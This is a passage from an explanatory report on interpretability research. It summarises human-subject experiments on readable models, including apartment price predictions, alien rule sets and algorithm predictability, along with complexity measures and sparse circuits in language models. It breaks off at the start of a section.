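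A small deviation from the model's prediction is good only when the model is right. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than people on average, so they gained by staying close to its predictions, while on the unusual apartments they gained by moving away from them. A person could be good at predicting the model and still do badly at both.

The researchers used the models' coefficients to find unusual apartments. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, so a small apartment with too many bathrooms would get a price that was far too high. The eleventh test apartment was real and had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. The researchers invented the twelfth, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models' predictions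 for it rounded to $1.5 million. It had no real selling price, but the researchers were confident that this was too high. They always showed these two apartments last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

### Results with visible and hidden coefficients

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, all crowd workers in the United States. About 250 saw each version of the model, and another 250 or so had no model. Everyone practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, before starting on the twelve test apartments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ten ordinary ones:

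| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
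| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were the best at predicting their model, with about half the error of those who saw eight coefficients. This supports counting features when the goal is a model that people can predict. However, seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. The group that saw all eight had the largest prediction error, even though it had the most information about its model.

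Even for the smaller model, participants' average error was $132,000, which was larger than the rounding step. Anyone who worked through the formula would have come within one step of the right answer, so at least some participants were not doing the arithmetic.

People did not follow the model more closely when they could predict it better. In the preregistered comparison, the average deviation was $155,000 with the visible two-feature model and $151,000 with the hidden eight-feature model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so it could have missed a small effect but probably not a large one. People did report slightly more confidence in the visible two-feature model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

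How the model was presented made little difference to accuracy either. Having any model cut the average error by more than $80,000, while average errors across the four versions differed by at most $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price. People would have done better by trusting the model more. Copying its rounded prediction every time would have given an average error of about $165,000, based on the apartments' listed prices.

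People who saw the coefficients corrected the model's $1.5 million estimate for the three-bathroom apartment significantly less than people who didn't. The average estimates in the four groups ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. The researchers had predicted a difference but not its direction, because understanding a model might help people spot its mistakes or might make them more inclined to follow it. They had suspected that seeing the coefficients would help.

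For the two-bathroom apartment, the four groups did not differ significantly in how far they deviated from the model, but people who saw the coefficients estimated the real price less accurately. People without a model were more accurate than those with one, even though having a model had improved estimates of ordinary apartments.

The second experiment divided prices by ten to match typical American ones, because New York prices might have confused participants from elsewhere in the country. It repeated the test with 750 new people. The average simulation error was $12,000 for the visible two-feature model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. Deviation in the preregistered comparison again did not differ significantly. This time the researchers predicted that people who saw the coefficients would correct large mistakes less, and the results for the three-bathroom apartment matched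 that prediction. This makes the finding much more convincing than it was after the first experiment, when the researchers had not predicted its direction.

### How far people moved towards the model

Deviation has a weakness as a measure of following. A person whose final estimate is close to the model's may have changed their mind after seeing its prediction, or may have agreed with it all along. The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants and the original New York prices, used a measure called weight of advice to separate the two:

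weight of advice = |u_2 − u_1| / |m − u_1|

Here u_1 is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction, and u_2 is their estimate afterwards. Suppose someone first says $800,000, learns that the model predicts $1.2 million, and changes their answer to $1.1 million. Their estimate has moved $300,000 of the $400,000 towards the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Ignoring the model gives 0, averaging the two estimates gives 0.5, and adopting the model's prediction gives 1. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the researchers left those cases out.

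The researchers collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before introducing the model. In a pilot, they had shown the model after each estimate, and people with the visible two-feature model began making first estimates closer to its predictions before seeing them. These participants had probably picked up the prices per bathroom and per square foot and started using them. This complicated the experiment by making the starting points unequal, but it also suggests a possible benefit of a small, readable model, since people can learn from it and apply it to new cases.

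The average weight of advice was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The preregistered comparison found no significant difference between 0.64 and 0.60. A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

The preregistered comparison changes both the number of features and whether people can see the coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also analysed the two changes separately. The number of features had no significant effect on deviation in any of the first three experiments, or on weight of advice in the third. The effect of seeing the coefficients varied between experiments. In the first, people who saw them deviated slightly more from the model on ordinary apartments. In the third, they deviated less and gave the model significantly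 more weight, which helped them because the model was usually more accurate than they were. The usual summary of the study, that readable models made no difference to how closely people followed them, therefore oversimplifies the effect of visible coefficients, although it is right about the number of features.

The third experiment also failed to reproduce the problem with unusual apartments. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who did not.

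### Anchoring or information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for why the problem had disappeared. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its high prediction for the three-bathroom apartment fairly well, so they had a high number in front of them. Those who saw a black box tended to assume that it would account for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, people instead saw their own first estimate, made before they knew anything about the model.

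The other explanation is information overload. With coefficients on the screen, people may have paid less attention to the apartment and missed that it had three bathrooms and one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment without the model.

The fourth experiment tested these ideas with 800 new participants and only the two-feature model. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. For half of them, a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The test included the three-bathroom apartment from before and a more extreme one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

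| Apartment | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, with warning | Hidden, with warning | Model's prediction before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million | $1.52 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million | $1.14 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients were again closer to the model's predictions, by about $110,000 per apartment. Nobody had guessed the model's prediction beforehand, so anchoring on such a guess cannot explain this result. Anchoring may still have added to the effect in the earlier experiments.

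With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank to about $50,000 and was no longer significant, so the warning may have reduced the effect without removing it.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't establish it. The warning drew attention to the layout and also told people to consider it when making their estimate, which could lower the estimates even of people who had already noticed it. People may also have noticed the three bathrooms but accepted the high price because the screen showed that each one added $350,000. A warning could weaken that effect too. Overload should also be worse with eight coefficients than with two, but the fourth experiment produced the effect with only two and did not test eight. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record what people looked at or ask them to think aloud, so they could not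 observe people's reasoning directly.

It is also unclear whether a model's size affects how well people catch its mistakes. The researchers dropped the eight-feature model from the fourth experiment because the number of features had not seemed to matter much for catching mistakes. But in their own analysis, the number of features had a significant effect on deviation for the three-bathroom apartment in both the second and third experiments.

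The experiments suggest some changes that would be fairly easy to make. A system could flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate before showing the model's, or hide the coefficients until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment supports flagging unusual cases, but its warnings came from researchers who already knew which apartments were unusual. A working system would need to detect such cases itself.

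### How widely the findings apply

All the participants were crowd workers estimating prices in one neighbourhood, with linear models, in a single short session. An estate agent might have noticed immediately that three bathrooms in 726 square feet was strange. The evidence about catching mistakes is especially narrow, because it comes from three apartments, two of them invented, which the model overpriced for the same reason. The experiments did not test other kinds of large error, such as a prediction that ignored a fault that lowered the apartment's price.

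Details unrelated to size may also have put participants off either model. The two-feature model used only bathrooms and floor area, which may have seemed an odd pair. The eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to offset its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and participants may have taken this for an error.

The researchers could easily design the unusual apartments because they could read the coefficients and see what would go wrong, so the study is not an argument against readable models in general. Someone checking a model before a bank or hospital adopts it is in much the same position as the researchers, with time to look for weak points and no individual price to estimate. Lay participants who looked at the same coefficients case by case were less likely to correct the model's mistake.

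Defenders of readable models also reject the idea that people should follow them more. Rudin and colleagues argue that such models let users decide whether to trust them, and that users may decide not to. This is a fair objection to counting low deviation from the model as a success in every case. But in these experiments the researchers knew when the model deserved trust. If seeing the two-feature model had helped people decide, it should have moved their estimates closer to the model's on ordinary apartments and further away on unusual ones. It did not reliably do either.

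### Later studies

Other researchers have since tried related tasks, but none of the studies below repeats the original design exactly. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 crowd workers to compare two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Workers saw a bar chart of each model's most important features and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The correct answer was the New York model, because the test used New York listings.

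The charts showed between 1 and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on whether workers chose correctly. Dinu and colleagues questioned whether people's ability to predict a model is a good proxy for how useful an explanation is, though they did not dispute that smaller models are easier to predict. Their result is weak evidence that size is irrelevant, because most groups did little better than guessing, which left little chance for the number of features to help or hurt. Workers who saw a placebo explanation, with bars of random length, were right 54.8% of the time, while those who saw real explanations were right between 50.9% and 61.6% of the time, depending on the method. The number of features shown in a chart is also a different measure of size from the number of features a model uses.

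In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing people a model's workings, using a different kind of model. Their 280 participants forecast hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time, with a model that adds up a separate curve for each of six features. Only some participants saw the curves. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose it, compared with 60.2% of the rest. The average error was 108.8 bikes with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant.

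Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts had a much clearer effect. When they could change the forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged. The curves may still help slightly, since errors were lower with them in all three versions of the task. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting an effect of that size reliably would have required 1,289 participants. Participants also saw the curves only once, before they started forecasting, and nobody checked whether they had studied them.

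To see whether expertise matters, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, ran one study with laypeople in an investment game and another with real-estate experts estimating apartment prices. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, explanations significantly changed how users processed information. SAFE's *(Tho)roughly Explained*, a summary of the underlying project, describes apparent confirmation bias, with users adjusting their beliefs in ways that confirmed what they already thought. These studies give a reason to doubt that experts would use visible coefficients impartially, though they did not compare large and small models.

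Interviews can provide some of the missing evidence about how people reason. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants estimated house prices, salaries or energy use using an AI prediction and a few similar cases. One participant noticed that the AI's predictions for the similar cases were all too low, and raised their own estimate above its prediction. Another found the AI's errors on similar cases hard to use because some predictions were too high and others too low. A third checked only that the system's adjustments went in a sensible direction, then followed the value it gave.

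## The alien recipe and medicine experiments: which kinds of complexity slow readers down

The apartment experiments varied only one kind of size, the number of features. A set of rules can grow by having more rules, longer rules, more new terms to learn, or more repeated conditions. A researcher who wants to penalise complexity during training has to decide which of these to count. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied them separately and timed how long people took to use the rules. They describe the same experiments at greater length in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

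### Rules about aliens

Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens. The system had learned what each alien liked to eat in different settings in the recipe version, and which drugs suited each alien's symptoms in the medical version. Nobody knows beforehand what an alien should eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a different alien, which discouraged people from carrying over what they had learned about the previous one. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods were grains and which drugs were antibiotics, so a large vocabulary was no advantage.

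The rules formed a decision set, a group of if-then rules that a reader can scan for the one that applies. Lage and colleagues wrote the rules by hand to control their structure exactly. In plain English, one of their short examples reads:

1. If the alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants spices, or vegetables and grains.
2. If the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm, it wants dairy or vegetables.

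Suppose an alien is nodding and grumpy on a sunny day. In the simulation task, the participant picks food that will satisfy the alien. The first rule applies because the alien is nodding and the weather is sunny, but the second doesn't because it isn't raining and the alien isn't calm. The alien therefore wants either spices or both vegetables and grains.

In the verification task, the participant sees a proposed meal, such as carrots and rice, and decides whether the alien will be satisfied. Carrots are vegetables and rice is a grain, so the answer is yes.

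In the counterfactual task, one observation changes, and the participant decides whether the answer changes too. If the weather turns rainy, the first rule no longer applies, but the second does, because the alien is grumpy. It now wants dairy or vegetables. The meal includes carrots, so the alien is still satisfied and the answer stays the same. The participant has to work through the rules twice and compare the results, which probably explains why people made the most mistakes on these questions and usually took the longest to answer them.

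Lage and colleagues tested three kinds of complexity, each in its own experiment:

- **Size:** the rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output.
- **New concepts:** the rules used 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, either with names or without.
- **Repetition:** the conditions that mattered for the question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

They called the new concepts cognitive chunks, borrowing a term from psychology. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, but that one item can contain a lot of information. For example, someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA can remember the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine.

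In the experiments, a chunk was a combination of conditions that could recur in several lines. The rules either spelled it out each time, as in "calm, or nodding on a sunny day", or defined it once under a name, such as "relaxed", and used the name from then on. Lage and colleagues expected the names to save time.

### What added time

The team recruited 150 crowd workers for each experiment in each domain, 900 in all. Each person did all three tasks at every level of complexity in their experiment, so the main comparisons were between the same person's answers to different questions. The team timed only correct answers and adjusted for each person's average speed. The table gives the estimated change in response time:

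| Change to the rules | Medicine | Recipes | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds | Medicine only |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds | Medicine only |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds | Both |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds | Both |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds | Neither |

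The last column follows the regression table, which contradicts the text of the two papers. Lage and colleagues write that lines and output terms had a significant effect only for recipes, but their table shows a significant effect only for medicine. After correcting for 66 coefficients, a result is significant if its p-value is below about 0.0008. The p-value for extra lines is 0.00001 for medicine and 0.003 for recipes. The estimates are similar in both domains, so the error matters little for the overall finding.

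Lage and colleagues concluded that new concepts slow readers most, then size, then repetition. The result for concepts is the clearest, but a new concept and an extra line are not equivalent units. The questions required people to use every new concept, but people could skim past lines that didn't apply. That may explain some of the gap between six seconds and one. Piltaver and colleagues found something similar in decision trees, where the questions on the way to the answer slowed people more reliably than the total number of leaves.

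The ranking also compares results from separate experiments with different participants, although Lage and colleagues justified recruiting for the experiments one after another by saying they would not compare them directly. This is probably not a serious problem, because each estimate comes from comparing participants with themselves.

Repetition's low ranking should be read with caution. One more repetition slowed readers by an estimated amount about equal to that of one more line, or slightly larger. The effect was not statistically significant, partly because the estimate was less certain, and the experiment tested only two to five repetitions. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers who try to stop rules from overlapping might do better to work on length and new concepts. That is a reasonable priority, but the experiments don't show that overlap doesn't slow readers down.

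The most surprising result was that people were faster when the rules spelled out a combination in full each time than when they defined it once as a named concept, even though spelling it out made the lines longer. Each definition needed its own line, but the rule sets with named concepts had only three extra lines on average. At the rate in the table, these would add about three seconds, so length alone does not explain a gap of 8 to 13 seconds. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work out the answer from one long line than from two short ones.

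This is consistent with Miller, because "CIA" saves effort only for a reader who already knows it, and participants had to look up the meaning of each new name in the experiment. Someone who used "relaxed" every day might well find the shorter lines faster. Many researchers build models that learn intermediate concepts because they assume these make the models simpler, so Lage and colleagues asked for a follow-up with more familiar concepts. If a bank invented a term such as "thin file" for applicants with little credit history, it might slow down a new loan officer and help an experienced one.

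### Why accuracy did not change

No change to the rules had a statistically significant effect on whether people answered correctly, but the type of task did. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions in medicine, and less than a fifth as high in recipes.

One reason may be that Lage and colleagues had removed the people most likely to make mistakes. Everyone began with three practice questions, and anyone who got one wrong received three more. The analysis excluded anyone who made a mistake in both sets, as well as six people who had spent more than five minutes on a single question. That left 367 of the original 900 people, or 41%.

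This was reasonable because real users of such a system would normally have some training, which a short online study could not provide, and many of the workers were rushing to get paid. But the results describe people who were already comfortable with combinations of "and" and "or". For others, an extra concept might have led to wrong answers as well as slower ones.

The instructions also made complexity more likely to affect response time than accuracy. The team told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, so a careful person could make up for a harder rule set by spending longer on it. When the team tried time limits in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply because people guessed as time ran out. Extra complexity might therefore lead a loan officer with a long queue to make mistakes, even though it only slowed these participants down.

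The pay worked against the instructions, because everyone received a flat $3 and finishing sooner meant a higher hourly rate. The study took 19 minutes on average. Participants also rated the difficulty of each question after answering it. Each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and in general the ratings followed response times. The ratings may partly reflect the pay. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that workers on a flat fee may dislike slow questions because these lower their hourly earnings.

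Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one of the two domains, 19 clearly pointed the same way in both. Lage and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that there may be general principles for designing explanations. However, the two domains had identical logic with different words, and none of the participants had to treat a patient. The consistency therefore shows that the wording made little difference, but not whether doctors with real patients would respond in the same way.

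### Counting the steps

Counts of lines and concepts apply only to rules, so they can't be used to compare a rule set with another kind of model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried a more general measure, the number of operations needed to run a model on a particular input.

In their example, one input reaches a leaf of a decision tree after five questions, and another reaches a leaf of the same tree after ten. At each question, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has arrived at a leaf, and compares the value with a threshold. That makes three operations per question, plus two at the leaf, so the first input takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations and the second takes 3 × 10 + 2 = 32. For a tree, the operation count measures the same thing as the question depth that Piltaver and colleagues had studied, in different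 units. It adds information only when a researcher compares trees with other models.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person ran three models by hand, each on one input: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose total is converted into a probability) and a small neural network with three units in its middle layer. For the last two, a worksheet broke the calculation into multiplications and additions. After running each model, participants judged what it would output if one number in the input changed slightly. They could see their earlier work but had no space to redo the calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on either question.

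| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The neural network result after the change was not significantly better than guessing. Working through a network by hand sometimes took more than half an hour.

People took longer as the number of operations rose, both on the first input and after the change. Accuracy fell clearly with the operation count only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, possibly because the counts varied less or because some people had not understood the worksheet. Their overall finding that accuracy falls as operations increase therefore depends heavily on the trees and on differences between kinds of model. The operation counts for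 logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more steps from that of a different kind of step. The suggestion that people struggle beyond about 100 operations has the same weakness, because only neural networks needed that many.

### Timing readers during training

Another approach is to measure readers directly instead of choosing what to count. The training objective described at the start added a penalty for each leaf to a tree's error. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) replaced the leaf count with the time people took to predict a model's output. If m is the average time people take on an input and T is a cap that excludes outliers, the model's score on that input is T − m, or zero if m exceeds T. The model's readability score is the average over a sample of inputs.

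Testing every model this way would be far too expensive, so the team did it in stages. For each dataset, they first trained 500 decision trees, using only ones that passed an accuracy threshold. They then tested one tree with people and used the results to estimate response times for similar trees, where "similar" meant relying on the same features to a similar extent. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

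estimated response time − uncertainty of the estimate

This rule favours trees that are probably fast to read, but it can also select trees the team knows little about. After ten rounds, the team kept the best tree it had found.

The readers were machine-learning researchers, and they never saw a size measure used to pick a tree. The process settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for sorting mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and on one with the fewest features for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Response times fell over the ten rounds in both cases, by more than practice alone seemed to explain.

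Both times, readers' speed led to a tree that was small in some respect, which is fairly good news for size measures. But it is hard to know in advance which respect will matter. In simulations, the best tree by one size measure could rank far lower by another. The team also found that measuring the right quantity on a small sample of inputs could work better than measuring the wrong one precisely. This supports running a small user study rather than optimising an untested size measure.

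However, the human evidence is limited to one small group and two datasets, and the team describes the results as trends. The team also tried using crowd workers, but their response times varied too much to guide the search at a reasonable cost. The two datasets differ in too many ways for us to tell why nodes mattered for one and features for the other.

### A score that depends on the reader

All of these counts give a model the same size whoever reads it. Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, proposed a cognitive complexity score that changes with what the reader already knows. They break an algorithm into the largest operations that the reader can handle as single steps, and then calculate

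score = sum over all operations of e^(conditions + inputs from earlier operations + 1)

where e is about 2.718. The exponent is the number of things a reader has to keep in mind for that step.

Suppose a shop wants its total revenue from a list of prices and quantities. Someone who knows only basic arithmetic multiplies each price by its quantity, which has an exponent of 1. They then add up the products, which depends on the multiplication and so has an exponent of 2. Someone who has learned the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results, does it all in one step. Lalor and Guo then limit the calculation to certain items:

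| Revenue to calculate | Basic arithmetic only | Knows the dot product |
|---|---|---|
| All items | e + e² = 10.1 | e = 2.7 |
| Items over $10 | e² + e³ = 27.5 | e² = 7.4 |
| Items over $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ = 74.7 | e³ = 20.1 |

They also scored two methods of recommending films. One predicts a rating from the overall average, adjusted for the film and the viewer. It scored 172 both for readers with high-school mathematics and for those who know how to multiply vectors. The other predicts a rating from the ratings of viewers with similar tastes, and scored 360 for the first group and 259 for the second.

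Unlike a plain count, the score reflects that a familiar concept makes an algorithm easier and an unfamiliar one does not. This fits the result for named concepts in the alien experiments. But Lalor and Guo derived the score from theories of memory and did not test it with readers. They chose an exponential because they expected difficulty to rise faster than the number of things to keep in mind, and they note that another curve could replace it. Under their formula, each extra condition in the table makes the task 2.7 times as complex, but they did not test whether the task also takes 2.7 times as long or causes more mistakes.

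Lalor and Guo see an advantage in the score needing no user study, since a computer can easily apply it to many algorithms. They suggest that a regulator could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, based on a reader with a high-school education. Such a limit would be hard to justify until someone has checked the scores against real readers, as Doshi-Velez and Kim require for any formal measure.

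### Predicting algorithms too complex to read

A person may not need to follow an algorithm's steps to predict what it will do. Most people could guess how a large language model would sort posts into political and non-political ones, although nobody could work through its billions of parameters. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

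- **Available:** the concept behind its behaviour comes easily to mind in that setting.
- **Compact:** its behaviour forms a single concept for the person, and not a mixture of unrelated ones.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. This is a narrower meaning than the usual one in AI, where alignment concerns human values and goals.

They tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media, with about 50 people per algorithm. Participants studied a feed for at least a minute, with posts that the algorithm ranked very high at the top and very low ones at the bottom. Nobody told them how the ranking worked. They then saw pairs of posts and predicted which one the algorithm would place higher, first in 10 practice questions with feedback and then in 30 test questions without it. The team had classified the algorithms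 beforehand:

| The algorithm ranks highest the posts with | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| The most likes | None |
| The best writing, as scored by a large language model | None |
| The largest share of commas in their punctuation | Available |
| The highest value of (likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views | Compact |
| The most likes, but with some positions swapped at random | Aligned |

People predicted 85% of pairs correctly for algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% for the rest. Guessing would give 50%. The least predictable algorithm that met all three conditions reached 79.6%, and the most predictable one that failed any of them reached 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the conditions did not significantly help.

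Compactness here means that a reader can treat something as a single concept, however many parts it has. A language model that scores writing quality is enormous, but most people think of "good writing" as one idea. The formula with likes, retweets and views has only three inputs, all visible on the screen, but they don't combine into anything a person would recognise. Popowski and colleagues base this condition on the same research on chunks as Lage and colleagues, and it likewise depends on the reader. A doctor may see a group of symptoms as one familiar disease, while a patient sees a list of unrelated facts.

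Compactness is hard to measure. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring it by the length of the shortest description of what the algorithm is meant to do, but they relied on their own judgement in the experiment and acknowledge that there is no clear line between compact and not compact. In an earlier run, they classed an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views as not compact, yet people predicted its rankings better than chance. Many of these people were using other cues that happened to give similar rankings, and accuracy fell when the team chose posts that removed these cues. The team left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a ratio of two features was a borderline case.

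Similar cues helped people in the final experiment. Only 133 participants described a ranking rule that closely matched the real one, and 125 of them were among the roughly 250 people whose algorithm met all three conditions. Others did well with the wrong rule. In the posts the team used, ranking by views or retweets gave exactly the same answers as ranking by likes. The test also paired posts from the top eighth of the ranking with posts from the bottom eighth, so people did not have to make close calls.

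The participants' task was also harder in one way than the task in the alien experiment, because they had to discover the rule instead of reading it. Ranking by commas fails the availability condition because nobody thinks of it, but anyone could count the commas after a one-line explanation. An algorithm that combines unrelated factors would need a longer explanation, and the reader would still have to do the arithmetic. The case for small models is therefore stronger when a model doesn't correspond to a familiar concept, as with many formulas for credit or medical risk.

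People who can predict an algorithm's usual behaviour may also fail to notice its mistakes. Popowski and colleagues point out that people often need to know how an algorithm works internally to detect its errors. Someone who thinks of a feed as "good writing first" can predict most of its rankings without knowing which kinds of good writing the language model scores badly.

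## Circuits in language models: counting connections as a measure of understanding

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People can't read it the way they would read a decision tree, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the units do and how they combine. Many look for circuits, and they often judge a circuit by how few parts it has.

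Most language models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero. Each unit therefore affects almost every unit it can, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reduced both problems by training models in which most weights are zero.

### Training a model with few connections

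The models are transformers, the usual design for language models, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers process the information at each token separately. Gao and colleagues trained their models to predict Python code. After each small adjustment to the weights, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and lowered the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

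They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model, switching off as many nodes as they could while it still did the task. A node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes information. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

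Switching a node off means freezing it at its average value over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input. An algorithm learns which nodes to leave on by minimising

total = error on the task + constant × number of nodes left on

This is the formula for fitting decision trees, with nodes in place of leaves. The team then adjusted each circuit until it just reached a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

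Their main measure of interpretability is the geometric mean number of edges over the 20 tasks. They multiply the 20 counts together and take the twentieth root, which stops one huge circuit from dominating the score. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, for example, the ordinary average would be 505, but the geometric mean would be 100.

### A circuit with nine edges

In Python, quoted text must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

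1. An early MLP layer computes two signals at each token. One is a quote detector, which is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is a quote-type signal, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention layer uses the detector to locate the opening mark, and copies the quote-type signal from there to the end of the text. If the copied signal is positive, the model outputs a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

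Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The detector and the quote-type signal are both positive at the opening quotation mark. The attention layer copies the positive quote-type signal to the end of the code, and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but only the circuit's nine edges play a part in this task. Gao and colleagues think that someone could probably work out this circuit without examples of the task. They doubt that this is possible for a circuit that counts brackets, whose six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network.

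### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. At any given error on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. The team also switched off the circuit and left the rest of the model running. Performance on the tasks dropped sharply, so the nodes in the circuit were necessary for the tasks.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but made the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and the model better at predicting code.

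The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build leading models this way. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that the training still takes much more computing power than usual, and that models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights are hard to keep interpretable.

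Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two together, along with "bridges" that translate one model's signals into the other's. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark after a double one. They call these results preliminary.

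### What the team checked besides size

Gao and colleagues write that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". To see whether people could understand the circuits, they interpreted three by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. They removed nodes that had little effect, described in words what each remaining node did, and tested the descriptions by changing the nodes' values. They had picked circuits that looked simple, so a typical one might take longer or be hard to describe clearly. They could only partly interpret one mechanism in the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

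The bracket-counting circuit allowed a more demanding check. A flat Python list such as `[1, 2]` ends with one closing bracket, while a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` ends with two. The circuit produces a signal at every opening bracket, averages it over the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested.

The average shrinks as the text gets longer if the number of opening brackets stays the same. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that in a very long nested list, the average would fall below the threshold and the model would output one bracket when it needed two. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The team could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched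 opening brackets in a comment before a flat list.

This is better evidence of understanding than a count of edges, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors on inputs unlike the ones they used to find it. The test resembles forward simulation, with the researchers as the participants. But nobody else tried to predict the model's errors without the circuit, so the result doesn't show how much the circuit helped.

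### Small circuits that do not match the model

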